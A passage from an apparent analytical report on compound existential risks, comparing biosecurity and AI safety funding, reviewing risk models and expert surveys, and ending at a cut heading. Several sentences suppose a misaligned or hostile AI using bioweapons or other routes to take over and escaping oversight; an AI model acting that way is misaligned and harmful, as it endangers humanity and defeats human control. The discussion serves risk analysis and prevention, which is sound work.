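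Delay can be useful even if deterrence fails. Suppose people have a 10% chance each month of discovering and stopping a hostile AI. An extra six months would give them a 47% chance. Respirators and early detection might provide some of that time by keeping power stations and governments working during an outbreak. The time would be worth much less if people thought the outbreak was natural, or if the AI used the delay to strengthen its position.

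Gruetzemacher also suggests some less obvious AI safety projects, including backup supplies of food and power. To stop a rogue AI, a government might have to shut down computer networks or even parts of the electricity grid. Officials would be more willing to do this if they knew people would still have food and medicine. Research on emergency food by groups such as ALLFED might therefore help with AI too. This preparation could be useful however the AI attacked, unlike a respirator.

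### Cotra's comparison of AI and biology

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Snyder-Beattie at Open Philanthropy, compared the two fields on the EA Forum using rough existential risk estimates of 20–30% for AI and 1–3% for biology. She still thought that a number of generalists working on AI should probably move to biosecurity, because it was much more neglected and had more straightforward work that could make a large difference. Snyder-Beattie estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes.

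The 1–3% estimate is essentially Snyder-Beattie's. When a commenter asked what it covered, Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to make worse bioweapons, whether they released them deliberately or by accident. She thought it left out a misaligned AI using bioweapons to take over. Since biodefence could help against that too, she said her comparison was somewhat biased in favour of AI. She didn't think the bias was large, because bioweapons are only one path to an AI takeover.

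The missing benefit could still be large relative to the biological estimate. If each risk is at the middle of its range, 25% for AI and 2% for biology, and a tenth of the AI risk involves bioweapons, that tenth is 2.5 percentage points, more than the whole biological estimate. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, the team believes its plan could at least halve biological risk. If the plan also halved the risk of an AI takeover using bioweapons, the total benefit would rise from 1 percentage point to 2.25.

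But that assumes an AI whose biological attack fails has no other way to win. If it would succeed by another route 80% of the time, the extra benefit falls from 1.25 points to 0.25, which is closer to Cotra's view that the bias is modest. Nobody knows the real value of either the tenth or the 80%, so we can't use this comparison to determine how much to add for hostile AI.

The two risk estimates may also overlap. Cotra doesn't specify whether her 20–30% for AI includes people using AI to make bioweapons. If it does, she has counted the same danger twice.

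Her advice to consider biosecurity depends on how much good another person could do in each field, so someone who rejects the idea that biodefence is AI safety work could still agree with her. A neglected field with practical work available can be a good choice even if the total risk is much smaller.

### Keeping the world stable

Managing AI well will probably require governments that can function and cooperate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. This agreement would be hard to negotiate or enforce if the two countries were at war with each other.

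Hotlines and arms control could help by making war less likely. An October 2025 RAND newsletter summarises research on six ways AI could lead to war, such as by giving leaders bad advice or making them fear a rival's future power. The researchers think AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, partly because institutions and crisis management restrain leaders. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on governments maintaining those safeguards.

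A rough calculation shows how much this indirect benefit might matter. Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century is equivalent to about 0.5% per decade. If the existential risk from AI is 10% without a war but would rise to 20% after one, the possibility of war adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk from AI. A project that halved the chance of war would remove 0.025 points.

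That is five times the direct benefit, because Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war is about 0.01% per decade, and halving it would remove 0.005 percentage points. Someone who cared only about existential risk might therefore value a hotline mainly for its effect on AI risk. But the increase from 10% to 20% is invented, and even the direction is uncertain. A nuclear war could make governments less able to manage AI, or it could destroy chip factories and give researchers more time.

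Biodefence could also improve stability, since a pandemic can distract governments and damage relations between them. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie cites an estimated chance of about 50% that another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 will occur within 25 years. That makes disruption by a pandemic much more likely than by a nuclear war. But a pandemic would probably do less damage to international cooperation than a nuclear war would, and it isn't clear that COVID-19 made AI harder to govern.

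### Institutions and skills that carry over

Some organisations already combine the two fields. On 1 October 2025, RAND merged its centre for biological threats with one that worked on AI and other technologies. RAND researchers have also run exercises in which participants respond to a crisis involving advanced AI. One set, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), pointed to a need for better biological surveillance and early warning.

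The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect overlap. Preparations in one area can reinforce those in another, for example when organisations share data and respond to new information in real time. A team that can quickly decide whether an outbreak is real might also be good at investigating a suspected AI incident, though it would need different technical experts.

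Arms control is more clearly connected to AI safety. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Arms control specialists have worked on the same problem, and some of their experience should transfer to monitoring large data centres, though it is less useful for checking what an AI model will do.

Manufacturing respirators builds very little expertise in AI. Almost any project teaches people something about management or government, so the benefit to AI safety is easy to exaggerate. If AI safety needs a particular skill, training people in it directly may be cheaper than funding a pandemic project and hoping the skill carries over.

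### What changes when the label changes?

Calling biodefence "AI safety" could attract money from people who worry about AI but wouldn't otherwise support public health. It could also change how organisations describe their spending without increasing protection. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for example, includes stockpiles for health emergencies in its assessment of Australia's ability to cope with AI misuse. Including them is reasonable, but a government shouldn't get credit for a new AI safety programme for relabelling masks it already owned.

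Private investment in biodefence can grow while public funding shrinks. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an EA Forum post, describes three biosecurity startups that raised a total of $49 million. The US government's 2026 budget proposal would cut $361 million from BARDA, an agency that funds vaccines and treatments for health emergencies. The post doesn't show that the investment caused the proposed cut, but it suggests that the startups may depend on agencies like BARDA as customers, so private investment might not replace public money for long.

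The new label could also favour the wrong kind of biosecurity. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told Wiblin that work on AI and biology has paid too little attention to defensive technology and too much to whether AI helps novices. Tests of AI models are easier to recognise as AI safety work than ventilation is, although ventilation might protect more people.

A funder can avoid these problems by asking what would happen without the grant. If money from an AI safety budget pays for respirators that nobody would otherwise have bought, people are better protected, whether or not the funder calls it AI safety work. If a health agency responds by buying fewer respirators itself, the gain shrinks or disappears.

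### How much AI safety work is biosecurity?

Some biosecurity plans and budgets also include AI safety work. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to its technology priorities and recommended investing in AI model evaluations and safeguards. Snyder-Beattie said in 2025 that most of his biosecurity budget went to prevention, which included work on guardrails for AI models.

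Filters that block help with bioweapons are clearly biosecurity work because they make it harder for people to misuse AI in biology. The same is true of testing whether a model can give that help and vetting scientists who want access to a less restricted version. Preventing theft of a model also counts if thieves could remove its safeguards.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is less straightforward. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that making an AI follow its users' aims more faithfully can increase the risk of misuse if those aims are dangerous. Training the AI to refuse some requests would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which ones. The people who controlled the training could also still misuse the AI themselves.

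Alignment could nevertheless prevent many biological catastrophes if hostile AI is a major source of them. In the calculation based on Cotra's figures, a tenth of the 25% AI risk involved bioweapons. Alignment research that halved the AI risk would therefore remove 1.25 percentage points of risk from biological attacks by AI, while halving the estimated 2% biological risk would remove only 1 point. The result depends on the figure of a tenth, which is invented, but it shows that a biosecurity funder could miss a large benefit by considering only projects labeled as biosecurity.

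### Counting each benefit once

Suppose a respirator programme removes 0.3 percentage points of existential risk from pandemics that don't involve AI, 0.4 points from people using AI to make pathogens, and 0.1 points from hostile AI, for a total of 0.8 points.

A biosecurity organisation might report a benefit of 0.7 points, because it counts everything except hostile AI. An AI safety organisation might report 0.5 points, because it counts misuse and hostile AI. Both figures are accurate, but adding them gives 1.2 points, which counts the 0.4 points from misuse twice. The actual total is 0.8, so a funder who added the figures would wrongly prefer the respirators to an equally expensive project that removed 1 point.

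The funder could instead estimate the programme's whole effect once and ignore the headings, or put the 0.4 points under just one of them. Under either method, the programme still gets credit for protecting against AI. The funder needs to use the same method for every project, because otherwise it could choose one that makes respirators look better than work that counts towards only one field.

Spending can be double counted too. If a biosecurity funder pays for safeguards on an AI model and researchers count the grant under both biosecurity and AI safety, each field may look less neglected than if the grant were counted once. The effect could be significant for the worst biological risks, where a few large grants may make up much of the total.

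## What models of compound risk exist?

A compound risk is the risk of a catastrophe that arises from two or more distinct events together, such as a pandemic that strikes while countries are recovering from a nuclear war. Researchers model these risks using methods such as formulas, diagrams and detailed scenarios. Most of these models only help people organise their thinking. The models that base their interactions on real numbers come from climate economics.

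| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | Fitted to data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers of defence | The chance that a risk gets past each of three defences | The chance of extinction, and which defence to strengthen | No |
| Threat × vulnerability × consequence | An estimate of each factor | One figure for the risk | No, as used for AI |
| Causal diagram | Judgements about what affects what | Routes from a cause to a catastrophe | No |
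| Accumulating harms | An account of how small harms weaken society | A scenario, and warning signs to monitor | No |
| Climate tipping points | Climate models, economic data and expert estimates | The cost of emissions, and the chance of tipping | Partly |

### Three layers of defence

Most harmful events come nowhere near killing everyone, because something stops them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the obstacles into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three:

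p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%.

Multiplying is correct even if the layers aren't independent, because g and e are conditional probabilities. For example, g is the chance that a disaster that has already got past prevention would spread around the world, rather than the chance that a typical disaster would.

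Halving any one of the three numbers halves the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how many times the available money could halve each number, rather than how many percentage points it could remove. In the example, taking five points off c would reduce the risk by a quarter, while taking five points off e would eliminate it.

A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid hit the Earth, the catastrophe would almost certainly be global, so spending money to stop it from spreading would achieve little. Deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies are better options.

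Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should cover all three layers when each has a reasonable chance of working, because the cheapest improvements in any one layer soon run out. Suppose that halving a layer's failure rate costs $1 billion the first time and twice as much each time after that. With $3 billion, a funder could halve one layer's failure rate twice, cutting the risk to a quarter, or halve all three once, cutting it to an eighth. With $1 billion, the funder could afford only one halving and would have no reason to divide the money.

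This advice treats extinction as the only outcome that matters. Prevention also protects people from the many disasters that humanity would survive, whereas resilience in this sense helps only after a global catastrophe. A funder who also cares about smaller disasters should therefore put more into prevention than the formula suggests.

The advice also assumes that work on one layer leaves the other two numbers unchanged, which may be false. Suppose there is an 8% chance of an attack by amateurs, which would have a 5% chance of becoming global, and a 2% chance of an attack by experts, which would have a 50% chance of becoming global. The total chance of a global catastrophe is 1.4%. A programme that stopped five-eighths of the amateur attacks and none of the expert ones would halve c, from 10% to 5%. But the chance of a global catastrophe would fall only to 1.15%, rather than the 0.7% expected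 if g stayed the same, because experts would account for a larger share of the remaining attacks.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers and between risks. They mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, but might also happen to hinder terrorists. They suggest extending their formula to several risks at once, which would require estimates of how spending changes each number in it. Their paper contains no such estimates and analyses no data.

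Even so, the formula shows how one catastrophe can make another worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 10% chance of starting, a 10% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance of that catastrophe causing extinction. The overall chance of extinction from the pandemic is 0.01%. After a nuclear war, with hospitals and governments in ruins, the chance of the pandemic becoming a global catastrophe might be 40%, and the chance of that causing extinction 10%. The overall chance would then be 0.4%, or 40 times as high, even though the pandemic would be no more likely to start.

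### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

US security agencies often use a different formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In *Converging Risks* (May 2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) applies the threat, vulnerability and consequence model of risk to AI. Threat covers the people or systems that might do harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. FAS published the paper after a series of workshops with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI.

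The formula shows that there are several ways to reduce a risk. Polio vaccination greatly reduced people's vulnerability without eliminating the virus. During the Cold War, hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misunderstandings, and later treaties such as New START limited how much damage a nuclear war could do.

FAS argues that AI may increase all three factors at once by giving attackers new abilities, making important systems more complex and leaving less time to contain a failure. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the risk would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 times as high, an increase of about 238%. Adding the three separate increases would give only 150%. The difference, about 88% of the original risk, is the interaction term, which someone who studied each factor separately would miss.

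The same arithmetic applies to reducing the risk. Cutting one factor by a third would undo AI's effect on that factor but leave the risk at 2.25 times its original level. To cancel the whole increase through one factor alone, a government would have to cut that factor by 70%.

The figure of 3.4 is reliable only if the factors vary independently. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of doubling each factor and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so that each rises by 50% on average. If the three outcomes are independent, the average risk is again 3.4 times as high. If all three factors double together or not at all, the risk is either eight times as high or unchanged, which averages to 4.5 times as high. If the threat doubles only when vulnerability doesn't, the average risk is three times as high. The three averages alone aren't enough to tell which of these figures is right.

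The factors can also affect each other. If a government protects one target, attackers may choose another, so halving the first target's vulnerability might reduce the total risk by much less than half. FAS makes this point and calls the formula a heuristic "and not a literal equation". It cites a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox on the formula's limitations when applied to terrorism.

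It can also be unclear which factor a change belongs under. For cyberattacks, FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short companion to the main report, lists attackers' greater speed under threat and people's susceptibility to targeted deception under vulnerability. AI that writes more convincing messages could go under either. An analyst who counted the same 50% increase under both would multiply the risk by 2.25 instead of 1.5. Loss of control is even harder to classify, because weak oversight of an AI system is a vulnerability that could turn the system into a threat.

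FAS doesn't estimate any of the factors, so its version of the formula works best as a checklist. A funder can use it to check that they have considered hotlines and food stocks as well as attackers, but not to decide which measures to fund.

### Diagrams of cause and effect

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses a diagram to show why several risks might rise together, which formulas like these don't explain. Arrows lead from AI, through its effects on politics, security and information, to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters, misaligned AI and a lasting repressive regime.

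One route begins with rivalry between states. Besides pushing AI developers to cut corners, an arms race could divert money and attention from other dangers. If the rivalry led to a great-power war, governments would have more reason to use nuclear or biological weapons. In another route, misinformation on social media could make people less willing to cooperate during a pandemic. A more direct route is people using AI to design pathogens.

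Such a diagram can reveal common causes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find that tension between states affects five of the six risks, while AI surveillance affects only the risk of a repressive regime. They tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve particular attention, but describe deductions of this kind as "speculative at best". Counting arrows is a poor way to set priorities, since five weak effects may matter less than one strong one. The count also depends on how people divide up the risks. For example, splitting biological threats into natural and engineered pandemics could add an arrow without changing the threats themselves.

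The diagram is more useful for avoiding double counting. In it, cyberattacks matter only because they worsen relations between states. If that is right, a funder who has estimated the full benefit of better relations shouldn't add a separate benefit for preventing the tension that cyberattacks cause.

In the diagram Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, all the arrows run from AI towards the risks, and none runs from one catastrophe to another. The diagram can therefore represent a shared cause, but not, for example, a nuclear war that leaves people vulnerable to a pandemic. It also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could reduce risk.

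Turning the diagram into a model that produces probabilities would take a lot of information. If three conditions affect the chance of nuclear war and each is either present or absent, an analyst would need the chance of war under eight combinations. With ten conditions, there would be 1,024. Simplifying assumptions can reduce the number, but the analyst has to justify them. In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called the arrow from AI to engineered pathogens speculative. The laboratory trials and expert surveys on AI and biology now give some idea of how strong that effect is, but most of the other arrows still have no numerical estimates.

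### Harms that build up

A society could also weaken over time until it can't survive a shock it would once have absorbed. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this "accumulative" route with a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. AI has spread so much false information that public debate hardly works, household devices are easy to hack, governments monitor their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these problems would destroy civilisation by itself. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

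The structure has four stages: something disturbs one part of society, the effects spread to other parts, feedback makes them stronger, and the whole system crosses a threshold. An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the chance of a shock large enough to cause collapse is 0.1% per decade in a healthy society. Widespread disinformation or an unstable financial system would each raise it to 0.7%, because a smaller shock would then be enough. The two together would raise it to 10%, because even smaller shocks, which are much more common, would be enough.

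| Weaknesses present | Chance of collapse per decade | Increase over a healthy society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1% | – |
| Disinformation only | 0.7% | 0.6 points |
| Unstable finance only | 0.7% | 0.6 points |
| Both | 10% | 9.9 points |

Each weakness alone adds 0.6 percentage points of risk, but together they add 9.9, so the interaction term is +8.7. The projects that repair them are still substitutes. If society has both weaknesses, repairing either one removes 9.3 points of risk, and repairing the other then removes only 0.6. A funder should make sure that someone repairs one of them, and can worry much less about the second.

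That conclusion would reverse if either weakness alone were enough to raise the chance of collapse to 10%. Repairing only one would then achieve nothing, so the two repairs would be complements. Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where the threshold is or how much each harm contributes, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. She replies that modern societies are far more connected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, since most of them recovered.

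Another objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real and recommends monitoring many parts of society for signs that they are approaching a threshold. That seems sensible, but monitoring is much less useful if nobody knows which signs to look for. Kasirzadeh leaves simulations and checks against historical data to future work, so the accumulative route remains a plausible hypothesis without an estimate of how likely it is.

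### Looking for weaknesses instead of hazards

Kasirzadeh's argument belongs to a wider body of research that pays less attention to what might strike humanity and more to why the blow would do so much damage. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard. A city is vulnerable if its buildings and institutions can't withstand a strong one, and exposed if it lies in an earthquake zone. The earthquake is a disaster for the city only if the city is both vulnerable and exposed. The security formula included the size of the harm instead of a separate factor for exposure.

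Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by their origin. Some are part of being human, such as our need for regular food. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, such as a warning system for supervolcanoes. Careless design creates others, such as centralised power grids that a solar storm could knock out. Governments maintain some on purpose. For example, a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack may strengthen deterrence, but it makes an accidental war more likely.

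This approach's main practical advantage is that one measure can protect against several hazards. Suppose a society faces ten independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing collapse. The total chance of collapse is 9.6%. Eliminating one hazard reduces that chance only to 8.6%, whereas halving the society's vulnerability to all ten reduces it to 4.9%. Food that people can produce without sunlight, for example, could be useful after either a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

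Halving vulnerability to every hazard might cost far more than eliminating one, so general resilience isn't necessarily the better investment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether money does the most good when spent on specific risks, on groups of risks or on reducing the conditions that weaken defences against all of them.

Protection against one hazard can also increase vulnerability to another. *No Place to Hide*, a review of regional resilience to seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks, finds nowhere on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficient food production, good government and decentralisation all help, but many of these qualities conflict with one another, which a single resilience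 score would hide.

Liu and colleagues give the example of AI that improves surveillance, which could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government control its people, or reveal hidden nuclear forces and so weaken deterrence. An evaluation that covered only pandemics would count the surveillance as a benefit and miss both dangers.

*Converging Risks* also describes two opposing views of how much organisations can do to prevent accidents. According to normal accident theory, serious accidents should be expected in complex, tightly connected systems, because small failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic, since aircraft carriers and air traffic control have achieved good safety records through constant vigilance and learning from mistakes. If normal accident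 theory is right about AI, a funder should favour simpler systems with fewer connections, whereas training and oversight may be enough if the optimists are right.

Liu and colleagues support their categories with examples but do not quantify them. Their formula has the same weaknesses as the security formula, including that its factors can depend on each other.

### Putting numbers on climate tipping points

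Climate economists have gone much further in modelling compound risk. A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes into a different state, often irreversibly. One such change can make another more likely. For example, meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet could help disrupt the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards.

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) adds five climate tipping points to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. They are the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the reorganisation of Atlantic currents, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions.

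Each change's chance of starting in a given year depends on the temperature and on which of the others have already started. For example, if two independent events each have a 1% chance of happening in a year, each has a 39% chance of happening over 50 years, and there is a 16% chance that both will. If the first event instead raises the yearly chance of the second to 5%, the second event's chance over 50 years rises to 54%, and the chance of both rises to 30%.

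The model then finds the emissions policy that maximises expected welfare. Its main output is the social cost of carbon, the cost of all future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Cai and colleagues calculated this with and without tipping points. They also compared the standard DICE assumptions about people's preferences with a version they consider more realistic, which treats attitudes to risk separately from willingness to shift consumption over time.

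| | Standard preferences | Revised preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tipping points | $15 | $36 |
| Five interacting tipping points | $28 | $116 |

The revised preferences alone add $21 and the tipping points alone add $13, but together they add $101, so the interaction term is $67, more than half the final figure. Much of the damage from tipping points occurs far in the future, so it has little effect on the result unless the model gives enough weight to later generations. Anyone building a similar model of existential risk would also have to decide how much weight to give future people.

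Interactions among the tipping points themselves matter much less on average. The social cost of carbon is $116 with these interactions, $109 without them, and $121 under the most pessimistic expert views about them. Some tipping points make others less likely, which partly offsets the harmful links. Cai and colleagues also chose cautious values.

Averaging over 10,000 simulated futures, though, hides the large effects that interactions have in particular futures. The social cost of carbon jumps if Greenland's ice sheet tips first, because the Atlantic currents are then in greater danger and can still be protected, but it falls if the currents tip first, because the worst damage is no longer avoidable.

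The model has real data behind some of its parts, but not all:

| Part of the model | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Carbon and temperature | Results from complex climate models |
| Attitudes to risk | Economic evidence, including returns on shares |
| Chances of tipping, and links between tipping points | An earlier survey of experts |
| Time for each change to unfold | Scientific understanding, tested over a wide range |
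| Economic damage from each change | The researchers' own assumptions |

Cai and colleagues call the damage estimates the most debatable part. When they vary these estimates and the speed of the changes, the result ranges from $50 to $166. So even this model depends on expert judgement for the interactions, which limits how accurate its results can be.

A later paper, *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021), reached a considerably lower estimate. It combined all eight tipping points that economists had studied and estimated damage from rising temperatures and sea levels separately for 180 countries. Together the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. In the model by Cai and colleagues, tipping points raised it by about 90% with standard preferences and more than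 tripled it with the revised ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one assumption. Dietz and colleagues wrote, in reply to a letter to the journal from Keen and colleagues, that their estimates were probably a lower bound but still informative.

### What a similar model of catastrophes would need

A model of AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could use the same structure. It would need a yearly chance for each catastrophe and an estimate of how each would change the chances of the other two. That makes six links, compared with twenty possible links among five tipping points. The model would also need estimates of how AI progress affects the risks before any catastrophe happens, and how much each project would reduce them.

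The task is harder than the small number of links suggests. Cai and colleagues could check their simplified climate against detailed physical models, but nobody has a detailed model of a world after nuclear war that includes its AI industry. Most of the numbers would have to come from experts, whose estimates of joint and conditional risks may be unreliable. Economists have a model of how the threat of one catastrophe changes the value of preventing another, but it takes these probabilities as inputs.

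Human behaviour is a further difficulty because attackers and rival states, unlike an ice sheet, may respond to what governments protect, as the hostile AI does when it switches from a pathogen to a cyberattack. The links in the model would therefore have to change with each project.

The climate results suggest that a rough model could still be useful. A funder might find that interactions barely affect the best budget today but would change it greatly after a particular event. For example, if a regional nuclear war badly damaged international cooperation, the case for pandemic preparedness could become much stronger within days. The funder could plan such responses in advance with few resources and without knowing exactly how likely the war was.

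## How well can joint and conditional risks be estimated?

A funder has a lot to estimate: the chance of each catastrophe, its links to the others, and the effect of each project. The number of links grows faster than the number of risks. Six risks form 15 pairs, and ten form 45. Estimates for pairs also don't show how likely three or more catastrophes are to coincide. Fully describing six risks, each of which either happens or doesn't, takes 63 separate probabilities, and a single project could change all of them.

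*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. But they also warn that estimating the links between parameters can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose.

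Each pair needs only one extra number, because the chance of both events is the same whichever one we start from:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Suppose a forecaster puts nuclear war at 4% and an AI catastrophe at 2%, and thinks the AI catastrophe would be three times as likely, at 6%, if there were a nuclear war. The chance of both is then 0.24%. To be consistent, the forecaster must also think nuclear war would be three times as likely, at 12%, if there were an AI catastrophe. Asking for both conditional probabilities is therefore a quick way to check for mistakes. But they don't show whether one event would cause the other, so they can't show whether preventing the war would also lower the risk from AI.

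### Twenty-four risks, one at a time

In the largest recent survey of AI risks, experts estimated each risk separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Shulman and Thornley use a far higher threshold of 5 billion deaths.

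The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Assuming governments and companies added no new measures against these risks, their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of them. Assuming "pragmatic" mitigation, meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, it was still at least 5% for all 24. It stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), unemployment and inequality (11%), and centralisation of power (11%).

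Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome, and they caution that the outcomes are probably correlated. The caution matters a great deal. If each risk had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one could be almost anything:

| How the 24 outcomes are related | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- |
| All happen together or not at all | 5% |
| They happen together within each of the study's seven groups, and the groups are independent | 30% |
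| All are independent | 71% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% |

The expected number of catastrophic outcomes is 1.2 in every row, so that figure can't help us choose between them.

The links between risks can also change which project looks best. Three of the study's estimates are 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% for inequality and unemployment. Suppose the inequality risk is independent of the other two, and that one project could eliminate the risk from dangerous capabilities while another could eliminate the risk from inequality.

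| How the two 12% risks are related | Chance of at least one of the three | Reduction from the capabilities project | Reduction from the inequality project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 31.1% | 9.4 points | 8.5 points |
| Separate disasters that always come together | 21.7% | 0 points | 9.7 points |
| One disaster listed under two headings | 21.7% | 10.7 points | 9.7 points |

The two 12% risks are perfectly correlated in both of the lower rows, but the better project differs. Stopping one of two disasters that share a cause prevents its harm but leaves the other, while stopping a single disaster listed under two headings removes both risks. A funder therefore needs to know why two risks are correlated as well as how strongly. The third case is realistic here, since Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong under both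 headings.

The study is also of little use for predicting what any particular project would achieve. The average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with mitigation, but the researchers described mitigation only briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind. The researchers also did not ask which measures would work. The estimates may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about those risks more than other experts do.

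### A tournament that asked for the total

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, did ask for a total. Its 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for accuracy and persuasion. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates:

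| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The forecasters' estimate of the total risk is larger than the sum of their estimates for each cause, and for extinction it is more than twice as large. Overlap between causes would make the total smaller than the sum. One possible reason for the gap is that the forecasters were also thinking of causes missing from the list. Another is compound risk. If a war and a pandemic each killed 6% of humanity within the same five years, the deaths would count towards the total but might not count under either cause.

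The gap could also come from taking medians. For example, three forecasters might put AI and nuclear risk at 1% and 5%, 2% and 2%, and 6% and 1%, and think the two catastrophes never happen together. Their totals are 6%, 4% and 7%, so the median total is 6%. But the median for each risk is 2%, and those add up to only 4%, even though each forecaster is consistent and all three assume the same interaction. The institute could avoid this by calculating each forecaster's gap before taking medians.

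The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This is a correlation between opinions, not between disasters, but it still matters to a funder who doesn't know whom to trust. Suppose there is an even chance that the pessimists are right and two risks are 20% each, or that the optimists are right and both are 2%. Each risk is then 11% on average. The funder should put the chance of both disasters at 2.0%, rather than the 1.2% given by multiplying 11% by 11%, even if both groups believe the disasters are independent. However, preventing one disaster would do nothing to prevent the other, because the link comes only from the funder's uncertainty.

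The tournament's conditional questions mostly concerned technology. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence, which could cheaply replace all human labour, arrived by 2070. Experts' estimates were 2% and 6%. These answers help a funder who expects rapid AI progress, but they don't show how a nuclear war would change the risk from AI.

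The participants also said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI. When dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in their final answers. This difference would make sense if they thought work on AI risk was underfunded.

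### A newer panel

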